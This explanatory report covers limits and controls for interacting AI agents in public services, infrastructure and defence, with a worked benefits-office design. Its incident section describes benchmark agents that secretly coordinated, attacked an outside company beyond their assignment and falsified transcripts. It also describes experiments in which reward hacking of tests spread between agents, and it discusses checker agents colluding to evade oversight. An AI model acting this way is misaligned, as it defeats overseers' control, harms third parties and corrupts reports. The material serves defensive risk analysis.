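# Limits and controls on interacting AI agents in government services, critical infrastructure and military operations

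## AI agents, how they affect one another, and the kinds of control

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps. It plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. Agents also increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. When several agents work in the same place, the behaviour of each starts to depend on the others, and rules that suit one agent can fail for the group. A deploying organisation, which puts agents to work and is responsible for them, therefore needs limits that control the whole group. These limits set what each agent may access, how much the agents may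 do together, who must approve an action, and how to stop them all.

### Agents and links

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) for the Australian government. The paper, one of the fullest recent accounts of such systems, divides an agent into a model and two layers of software. The model, today usually a large language model, does the planning. The "harness" turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The "scaffold" gives the model particular tools, a memory, or services such as email.

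A program that sends a document to a language model and files the summary is not an agent, because it has no loop in which it checks the result and tries something else. An agent given the same task might find that the document is missing, search another folder, request access and carry on. The harness can also make the agent wait at a checkpoint for a person's approval, so how much an agent does alone is partly a design choice. Some agents can create other agents to handle parts of a task, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, so the number of agents in a system can change while it runs.

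(US documents now use another name for the technology: since an executive order of September 29, 2026, federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence", hence titles such as NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a set of security controls that the US standards institute is drafting.)

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect each other's actions or information. Reid and colleagues call any channel that carries such an effect a link. Links include messages, files that two agents can both edit, and shared physical systems. For example, two agents that run separate pumps on one water main affect each other through the pressure in the pipe, even if they never exchange messages. Ten running instances of one design count as ten agents, each with its own view of the task.

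A multi-agent system can form without anyone intending it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' plain-language summary of the institute's report, distinguishes agents that interact because someone instructed them to from agents that interact incidentally because they have independent tasks in the same environment. Suppose two managers each have an AI assistant that looks after a calendar. One assistant moves a meeting, the other sees the change and moves a different meeting to make room, and the first then reacts to that second change.

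### How interaction goes wrong

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. For example, one self-driving car pulls right to let an ambulance through, as drivers do in the United States, while another pulls left, as drivers do in India, and they block the road.

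Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome even though another available outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Wars and lawsuits are examples, but conflict does not require hostility. Several agents managing fishing boats on the same lake can each increase their catch in response to the others until no fish remain.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation. In markets, the classic case, two pricing agents can each observe that the other matches every increase and keep raising prices at customers' expense, even though nobody told them to and they never communicated. For government and military users, collusion between an agent and the agent checking its work may be a more pressing problem. Such checks are a common safety measure, but they offer little protection if the two agents cooperate to get around them.

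Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to be mostly solved as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion can get worse as models become more capable, because these problems come from the agents' objectives, which more capable agents pursue more effectively.

These three classes cover agents that pursue their objectives competently. Much of what goes wrong is plain error, and when agents are linked, an error can pass from one to another and grow or spread in a cascade. For example, an intake agent misreads a date on a benefit claim, a second agent calculates a debt from that date, and a third sends the claimant a demand for payment. The last two agents did their jobs correctly on the information they had. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a more complex hypothetical cascade, in which a small flaw in how agents hand out subtasks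 makes them replan repeatedly until the traffic strains the system. Under that strain, some agents produce false outputs, others accept them as true, and one selects a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back to the rest.

In a correlated failure, many agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, data or instructions. If a hundred copies of a document-checking agent have the same blind spot, one style of forged certificate gets past all of them.

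Correlated errors also make it less useful to ask several agents and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents vote and each is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always err together, the figure is 10%, the same as for a single agent. Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a study of over 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

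### Why safe agents can make an unsafe system

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, states, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." This is true for several separate reasons, which call for different limits.

An agent that is right 99% of the time may be acceptable alone. If ten such agents work in sequence and none can catch an earlier mistake, the chain is right about 90% of the time. If each agent is right 95% of the time, the chain is right about 60% of the time. These figures are pessimistic because real chains catch some errors, but a tolerable error rate for one agent is still a poor guide to the error rate of ten.

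Linking agents can also combine their access. Suppose one agent can read personnel files but cannot send anything outside the organisation, and another writes to outsiders but sees nothing confidential. A reviewer who examined them separately could reasonably approve both. Once they are linked, however, the first could pass personnel files to the second, which could send them outside the organisation.

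An evaluation shows how an agent behaves only on the inputs that testers thought to supply, but in a running system its inputs are the outputs of other agents, including their mistakes. Language models are generally not trained to question whether the sender of an instruction had the authority to give it, so they tend to treat a request from another agent as legitimate.

Sometimes no agent is at fault, as in the calendar example, where every move was sensible. Even perfectly obedient agents can produce a result that is bad for everyone when the people behind them want incompatible things, as Hammond and colleagues point out in discussing conflict.

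The Australian documents do not quite agree on how much of this is new. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources writes that none of the failure modes is entirely new, and that the changes are in speed, scale and the scarcity of human oversight. The institute's full report calls some of them genuinely new. The disagreement matters less than it seems. Cartels, rumours and overfished lakes are old problems, and some old remedies carry over well, such as keeping an audit trail or giving each role only the access that its task needs (least privilege). But organisations also rely, without much thought, on staff who work slowly enough for a manager to step in, who make different mistakes from one another, and who want to keep their jobs. Agents offer none of these safeguards, so any control that depends on one of them needs a replacement.

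### Four kinds of control

Reid and colleagues sort controls by where they act on the path from cause to harm. The path begins with risk factors, which are conditions that make a failure more likely but are not failures themselves. One example is agents exchanging free-form text, which is easy to misread.

Prevention controls act before a failure, by removing a risk factor or interrupting the way it causes damage. In the benefit-claim cascade, the intake agent could pass the date in a fixed field instead of a sentence, and the next program could check it against the original form. Recovery controls act once a failure is under way. For example, a monitor detects that the number of new debts has tripled overnight, halts the letters and restores the previous day's records. Assurance activities establish whether those controls work. Staff might plant a false date and see whether anything catches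 it. Foundational controls supply what the others depend on, chiefly agent identities, logs and shared records. Staff need a log of which agent wrote which date, for instance, to know which records to restore.

The boundaries between the four kinds of control are loose in practice. A cap on how many agents may run at once could count as prevention, but the institute classes it as recovery because it limits the damage from agents that keep running after they should have stopped. The list covers measures that could in principle address each failure, and a system with measures of all four kinds may still be badly protected. The institute prescribes none of the measures and leaves the choice to the deploying organisation, because the same failure can justify light controls in one place and heavy ones in another.

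Recovery also cannot undo some actions. People can overlook this when they work with office software, where files are easy to restore. Once a demand letter has reached a claimant or a valve has released water, people can only repair the consequences. The harder an action is to reverse, the more important it is to have preventive controls and to have tested them.

### Who governs the agents

The controls an organisation can use from among these depend on whose agents are involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

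Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. It can inspect, change or stop any of them, and the main worry is whether its agents work well together. The arrangement still counts as singular governance if an outside company supplies the model, because the institute treats the organisation and its supplier as jointly deploying one agent.

Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because a common framework covers both. Each organisation can stop only its own agents. This is the first tier at which participants' interests diverge, which can lead to conflict and collusion.

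In open environments, no central authority governs the interaction, and an agent may have no reliable information about its counterpart. For example, a single agent can pose as four by registering identities that vouch for one another, which leads a reputation system to report all four as trustworthy. An organisation can respond by restricting its agent to a few tools and narrow goals, or by letting it deal only with agents that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards. The second option requires registries and reputation systems that are not yet widely established.

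Each tier adds risks to those of the tier before, while the organisation controls less of the system. An organisation can easily misjudge which tier its system belongs to. For example, an agency that builds an enquiry service for human callers may class it as singular governance because every agent in the design belongs to the agency. If a caller then uses a personal AI assistant to ask the questions, the system includes an agent that the agency does not control and may be unable to recognise, and limits written for the first tier no longer cover the system.

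### How common these systems are

In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted companies including online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups. They found that the companies had many agents but had rarely designed them to coordinate and had mostly not connected them. Coding tools were an exception, since they commonly have a lead agent that splits a job among worker agents. Some customer-service systems had a routing agent that passed each query to a specialist agent. Usually only one agent was active at a time and it received the full context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

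Surveys of large companies give higher numbers. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that 18% of large US companies were orchestrating several agents across workflows, up from 9% a quarter earlier. These figures come from a survey of 204 executives in April and May, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five points either way. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) gives 25% for multi-agent systems in the third quarter, compared with 6% across 2025.

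The figures of 9%, 18% and 25% may not show steady growth, because the last may be based on different wording. TechInformed reported an earlier KPMG survey in which 9% had reached orchestration and another 17% were developing or implementing multi-agent systems, for a total of 26%. If the 25% also includes companies that are still building these systems, it is no increase on the earlier 26%.

Other surveys do not settle how widely interacting agents are used. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling up agents of some kind, up from 27% a year before, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures do not show whether the agents interact. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, which draws on survey data and conversations with people who build these systems, found that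 only a small minority of enterprises had agents in meaningful production, and that multi-agent systems at scale were "rarer still". The findings may well differ because executives count pilots that engineers would not.

Designed systems are a growing minority among large companies. KPMG's sector breakdown covers banking, technology and asset management but gives no figure for utilities or public bodies. Survey questions about orchestration also don't capture systems that form by accident. A company whose staff run a dozen separate assistants on the same documents and calendars could truthfully answer that it doesn't orchestrate any agents. KPMG reported that 53% of large US companies deployed agents in the second quarter, and many of those companies probably have agents that affect one another without anyone having planned it.

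## Incidents and experiments in which agents failed together

The best-documented case of agents forming an unplanned system occurred at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company ran tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent tries to break into a test program through one specified security flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

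### The OpenAI incident

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that build them. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

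The trouble started with tasks that no agent could complete. The benchmark's developers had intended every task to be solvable, but they estimate that in 30–40% of the test programs the specified flaw cannot be used to break in. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. All the agents used the same internal service for ordinary work and found signs of one another there. One agent posted a request for help on the service, and three hours later 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

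The agents soon divided the work among themselves. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents that METR sampled had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Testing a single agent would therefore have understated what the group could do.

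The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. As far as METR could tell, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand took part, although agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. The attack was also unnecessary, because OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get around. They could have passed with answers they had worked out in the first few hours.

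Before the attack, agents had already used the same service to communicate in June, and their traffic caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI paused some evaluations, addressed the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and on July 6 switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. It restarted the experiments on July 7. By the next day agents were exchanging messages again, because they still had ordinary access to the service, which was enough to communicate.

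The ending also does not show that anyone had a working way to stop the group. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later.

METR based its counts on a nearly complete record of the messages, but its account of motives is less certain. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The same model ran about 5% of the agents involved, and nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, and the agreed questions did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked or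 whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

### How cheating spreads between agents

METR had no identical group of agents that never made contact, so it could not tell how much of the behaviour came from contact. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) made that comparison for a much milder offence, reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, in which agents were given programming problems with one faulty visible test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

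Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence that only teams received, which said that any code that passed the visible tests counted as accepted work, rather than to teamwork itself. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who worked without it.

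Contact between agents did matter once one of them had cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Catching the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. A plausible reason is that a rejected cheat still shows the next agent a method that passes the test, and no honest solution passes it. Removing rejected work from the record might stop this, but Vaid did not test it.

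Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat before the record marked a cheat as accepted, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the identical warning came afterwards. A later line stating that an audit had overturned the acceptance reduced copying, but only from 96% to 68%.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's work from six neighbours, none of it labelled as accepted. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Over three rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, and reached 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But all of this spread occurred on one programming problem. On the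 other problem Vaid used, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the 44% figure is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere.

The habit also carried over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Starting each task with a fresh agent seems to be an easy precaution.

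The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it encountered an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so an organisation needs to test the version it will use rather than assume that a particular supplier is safe.

The total of 20,111 agents makes the evidence look broader than it is, because it counts each agent once per round and about 80% of the total comes from a single OpenAI model. Every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass without cheating, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The comparisons within each experiment are still convincing, because agents given the same problem differed only in what they saw.

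### Ordinary failures

Most multi-agent failures involve neither attacks nor cheating. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular software frameworks for building such systems. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* derives a classification from close reading of 150 traces, which are logs of complete runs, and supplies more than 1,600 annotated traces. The scheme has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

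- System design failures include agents that ignore the task's instructions, repeat steps or lose track of the conversation.
- Inter-agent misalignment covers agents that fail to ask for clarification, withhold information, ignore one another's input or act against their own stated reasoning.
- Verification failures occur when agents stop too early, skip the check or check wrongly.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an early version of the work, which put 42% of failures in the first group, 37% in the second and 21% in the third. These are shares of the failures found, so they do not mean that agents misunderstood each other in 37% of runs.

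*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a finer breakdown under the same scheme, using what it describes as runs of its own agents. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of failures, actions that contradicted the agent's reasoning 13.2%, ignored instructions 11.8%, wrong checks 9.1%, missing checks 8.2%, failing to ask for clarification 6.8%, and withholding information under 1%. The inter-agent group made up 32.3%, but its largest category, actions that contradicted the agent's reasoning, can occur with only one agent. Fewer failures therefore depend on interaction than the group's name suggests, and much of the remedy is to build each agent well.

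The classification also has gaps that matter for public bodies. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with problems that developers had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found that 63% of those problems were of types the classification doesn't include. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of the traces for one kind of clash over shared data and found no cases. This result offers little reassurance to an agency whose agents all edit one case file, because the traces record conversations and tool use and were not designed to capture agents writing to the same record at once.

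The traces come from models as old as GPT-4o, as *ToMAS* (2026) notes, so newer models may no longer fail in these ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, in which agents worked for different people or organisations and each held information that the others could not see.

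No agent in those runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes redid a calculation, but they accepted statements such as "I have no access" without checking them. Lead agents often submitted their work before the agents they had asked could reply, and this happened more often in larger teams. Some reported that a document had not been provided when an agent they had never contacted held it. A system like this is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless something outside the agents checks what they tell each other. The scenarios were built to expose failures, so they show that current models tend to accept each other's claims without checking, but they provide little evidence of how often this would do damage.

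### How the arrangement of agents affects errors

If agents do not check one another unprompted, the designer can assign one of them to do it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared a single agent with four ways of arranging several agents. The researchers tested models from three companies on six benchmarks and gave every arrangement the same tools and computing budget.

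| Arrangement | How the work flows | Average success | Error growth (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work apart, and their outputs are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs, and the others also talk directly | 45.2% | 5.1 |
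| Centralised | A lead agent assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 4.4 |

The last column gives Kim and colleagues' estimate, based on the traces, of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. A value of 17.2 therefore does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. They estimate that wrong final results increase by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3 over a single agent. The average success rates imply even smaller differences: independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and the other three arrangements had failure rates within 3% of the single agent's. The worst figure comes from agents that never communicate, so it supports comparing outputs before combining them but is not evidence about how errors spread from agent to agent.

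The type of task mattered far more than these averages suggest. On financial analysis, which splits naturally into separate questions, a lead agent with helpers did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. An agency whose procedure runs in strict sequence may therefore do best with one agent. The main experiments used at most four agents and a side test used up to nine, so they don't show how groups of hundreds would perform. The newest models tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

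A later study, *From Spark to Fire* (2026), seems to contradict this result. It tracked how one error spreads and found that it quickly reached nearly every agent in groups that communicate through a hub, and spread more slowly in decentralised groups. The two results are probably compatible, because Kim and colleagues' lead agent checked what it received, whereas a hub that merely relays messages passes an error directly to everyone.

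*From Spark to Fire* also gives a condition for an error to start growing, βρ(A) > δ, where β is the rate at which the error passes along one link, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent has the same number of neighbours, ρ(A) equals that number. Suppose that in each round an error has a 10% chance of passing along a link and a 30% chance of being dropped. The error spreads if each agent has six neighbours, because 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 is above 0.3, but dies out if each has two, because 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 is below it. Cutting links can therefore contain errors even when the agents get no better, and a check on each link has a similar effect because it lowers β.

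### Whether narrow deployments escape these failures

These agents worked under conditions unlike those of a government help desk. The customer-service systems that Reid and colleagues found usually have only one agent active at a time. OpenAI's agents numbered in the tens of thousands, some ran for days, and their job was hacking, with the usual filters against it switched off. Vaid's agents faced rigged tests. There is therefore no good reason to expect the most dramatic findings, mass coordination and cheating that spreads through a network, in a four-step process whose agents see only a fixed form from the previous step.

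Agents in tightly scripted systems can still act on unchecked claims. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment with a highly scripted system made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. Together with the 488 scenarios of Shekkizhar and colleagues, this is the finding most likely to carry over to narrow deployments.

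The conditions that set off the cheating are also ordinary. An agency might count a case as complete when every field has a value, even though some applicants have no document number to enter. An agent could complete such a case by entering a placeholder, and any agent that can see the file could copy the method. Nobody knows whether agents would do this as readily as they copied code. An agency could test this before deployment by planting such an entry and watching what its agents do.

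How often such failures happen in live systems is unknown, and none of the studies here measures failure rates in a working public service, a utility or a military staff. For now, limits for those settings have to be based on how the failures work. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined incidents in one agent system in daily operation, where the failures set off no alarm and people discovered them hours to months later. A lack of reported incidents in government is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred.

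The limits below follow from that reasoning, and few of them have had a direct test.

| Failure | Evidence | Limit it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Supposedly isolated agents find a way to communicate | OpenAI incident | List every service the agents share, close unneeded channels and test the isolation |
| Agents with impossible tasks try to beat the check | OpenAI incident; Vaid | Let agents report a task as impossible, and cap their time and attempts |
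| One accepted cheat becomes an example for others | Vaid | Run checks that agents cannot see before marking work as accepted |
| Agents act on another agent's false claim | Shekkizhar and colleagues | Check the claim against its source before the next agent acts |
| Errors pass straight into the combined result | Kim and colleagues | Compare outputs before combining them |
| Hundreds of agents join one harmful activity | OpenAI incident | Cap the group's total actions, and have a stop that reaches every agent |
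| Agents falsify their own records | OpenAI incident | Keep logs where agents cannot alter them |

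## Deciding which tasks agents may do and mapping their connections

Before a deploying organisation can set sensible limits, it has to decide what its agents will do and find out how they affect one another. Take an invented benefits office with four agent roles:

- The intake agent reads claims and supporting documents.
- The eligibility agent proposes decisions, which a caseworker confirms or rejects.
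- The records agent edits claimants' details, including their bank details.
- The payment agent releases money, and 20 copies of it run at once.

### Whether the job needs an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. Reid and colleagues suggest another alternative, a fixed workflow in which an ordinary program calls a language model at set points and the model never chooses the next step.

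To judge whether a task needs an AI agent, staff can try to write down every step in advance. They can do this for the payment role, which is to confirm that a caseworker approved the claim, look up the account and send the amount. Ordinary payment software does this the same way every time, so 20 AI agents are hard to justify. Intake is a better candidate because claimants send letters, scans and photographs in no fixed order, and somebody has to notice what is missing and look for it. Suppose the office uses all four agents anyway because its supplier sells them as a package.

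### Rating each action

The office should rate the risk of each action rather than of the whole agent, because the same records agent can correct a misspelt street name or redirect a pension. For each action, staff ask how bad an error would be, whether they could undo it, how soon it would cause harm and how many people it could affect. The six agencies also recommend rating likelihood. That rating is the hardest to justify because there are very few published failure rates for agents in live public services.

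| Action | Severity of an error | Can staff undo it? | Time before harm | People one fault could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake copies a claim into fields | Low by itself | Yes, if the office keeps the original | Until another agent uses the entry | Everyone who used the same form |
| Eligibility proposes a refusal | High if the caseworker accepts it | Yes, until the claimant misses a payment | Days | Everyone in similar circumstances |
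| Records changes bank details | High | Yes, until money goes out | Until the next payment | One per change, but many if the fault repeats |
| Payment releases money | High | Often not | Seconds | Thousands, across 20 copies |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes criteria for how far to automate an action, treats reversibility as the most important because an error that staff can undo is only a setback. But reversibility depends partly on preparation. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility and notes that the deployment has to supply the backups and recovery commands that a rating relies on. The deployment also needs a guard against overwriting later changes. Without one, the office could restore last week's bank details and erase a correction that the claimant made yesterday. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out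 that human approval does not make an action reversible either. A payment is just as hard to recover after a caseworker has approved it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* assesses speed by comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, nobody can approve each action, so the organisation must either automate without individual approval or leave the action unautomated. A benefits office can often make time for review instead by holding payments until an overnight run.

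The office should let the worst rating decide how strict the controls must be, which is safer than averaging the ratings. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores physical agents, such as surgical robots, on twelve factors. These agents score 3 on autonomy, authority to act, reach of harm and reversibility, but average only 1.92. The framework still places them in its high-risk tier, but an organisation that looked only at the average could miss the danger.

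### Actions no agent may take

Some actions are so harmful or so hard to reverse that the office should forbid them. The six agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, backed by constraints that agents cannot override. For the benefits office, a short list might state that no agent may:

- change its own access or give access to another agent;
- delete or alter logs;
- connect itself to a new outside service;
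- pay an account whose details changed after the caseworker approved the claim.

The last rule forbids a combination of actions that are each permitted. Staff are unlikely to think of such rules while looking at one agent at a time, so they should return to the list after mapping the connections.

### Drawing the map

To draw the map, staff list what each agent reads, what it can change and who can give it tasks. They then draw an arrow wherever one agent's output can reach another, including through a person or an ordinary program.

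In the benefits office, the intake agent receives claimants' documents and sends a summary of each claim to the eligibility agent, which sends a proposal to a caseworker. Approved claims enter a queue that all 20 payment agents share. When a document contains a new address or bank account, the intake agent also sends the records agent a request to update the claimant's file. The payment agents take the account number from that file.

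Two of these links are dangerous. The link from intake to records lets an outsider's text change an official file, and the link from records to payment lets that change determine where money goes. A forged letter asking the office to "update" a claimant's account could therefore redirect a benefit even though every agent did its normal job.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes how an agent can mistake a finding for permission, which would make this more likely. If the intake agent notes that a "request appears documented", the records agent may treat the note as approval.

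The records and payment agents exchange no messages, so staff who drew the map from message logs would miss the second dangerous link. Reid and colleagues give a real example of such a hidden link from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

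Hidden links come in several forms, and staff need a different search for each:

| Hidden link | How to find it | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Shared records | For each file, database and queue, list the agents that can change it and those that read it | Payment agents read the account number that the records agent edits |
| A common model | List each agent's model, version and standing instructions, including those of any agent that checks others | All 20 payment agents misread the same entry |
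| A common data feed | Trace each input to its origin | Intake and eligibility both rely on one income feed, so neither can catch its errors |
| An outsider's agent | Ask suppliers which requests an agent handles, and assume that some claimants use AI assistants | A claimant's assistant writes the claim that intake reads |

The map should show which agents share a model, because their failures could be correlated. A shared model is not strictly a link, since nothing passes from one agent to another.

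Each link then gets a governance tier. Links among the office's four agents are singular, and a link to a bank's agent under agreed rules is federated. A link to a claimant's AI assistant is open, unless the claimant has signed in and accepted terms that the office can rely on. The tiers show which agents the office could stop and which it could only refuse to deal with.

### Finding unsafe interactions with STPA

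The map shows where agents affect one another but not which effects could cause harm. To identify those effects, the six agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method.

Older methods usually start with a system's parts. In failure modes and effects analysis, for example, analysts work out how each component could fail and what would follow. This would find a payment agent that crashes, but could easily miss the forged letter, because no component fails. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a physical case in which a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the devices worked as designed and disabled them all, and the cars blocked the ferry system until enough tow trucks arrived.

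STPA starts from the harm and works back through four steps:

1. Staff list the losses they want to prevent, such as a claimant being unable to pay rent. They then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the office sends a benefit to an account the claimant does not control. Reversing it gives a constraint: benefits must go only to accounts that the claimant controls. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards and naming no components in them.
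2. Staff draw who controls what. Commands point down and feedback points up. They look for any controller that lacks the information it needs, and for controllers that can issue conflicting commands. In the benefits office, a payment agent sees an account number but not who changed it or when.
3. For each command, staff ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. They record the circumstances, because the same command is safe in others. For example, "a payment agent releases money after an unverified change of bank details" is an unsafe command. So is ending a hold on payments before staff have finished checking.
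4. Staff work out why each unsafe command might occur, and why a safe command might not be carried out. The payment agent might release the money because the file does not show whether anyone verified the account. The remedy is to add that information and block payment without it.

Newcomers may get stuck on the fourth step, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure for it. The control diagram also leaves out some of what the map of links shows, such as a shared model, so staff need both.

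Doshi, Hong and colleagues adapted STPA to AI agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026). Their example is an agent that moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. They turn the analysis into four lists: actions to block, actions that must follow others, actions to allow, and actions a person must confirm. The benefits office could require a notice to the claimant's previous contact address after every change of bank details.

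Doshi and colleagues want a program outside the agent to enforce the lists. They tested the idea on a mathematical model of the calendar system. Their analysis quickly found ways for private data to leak when the model had no rules, but found none with the rules in place. The guarantee depends on someone labelling private data correctly, and the researchers had not yet built the enforcement program.

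The evidence for STPA itself is favourable but limited. Leveson and Thomas, who promote the method, write that in comparisons it found everything older methods found and more, at much lower cost. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) supports only part of this. Participants using STPA were 12% more effective than those using failure modes and effects analysis but took 22 minutes longer. They were 21% more effective than those using fault trees, another established method, but took 28 minutes longer.

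*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) also treats cost as the main obstacle, and warns that an AI tool used to speed up the work needs its own hazard analysis. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), analysts have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. A small office could reasonably start with the few commands it rated most severe, which here are changing bank details and releasing money.

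### How ratings and maps fail

Actions that look harmless one at a time can do damage together. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, measured how often harm came from a sequence of individually plausible actions. The rate ranged from 5.7% to 37.6% across models and averaged 21.0%. These were safety tests, so the figures do not measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary work, but they show that checking each action separately is not enough. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods, identifies the same problem.

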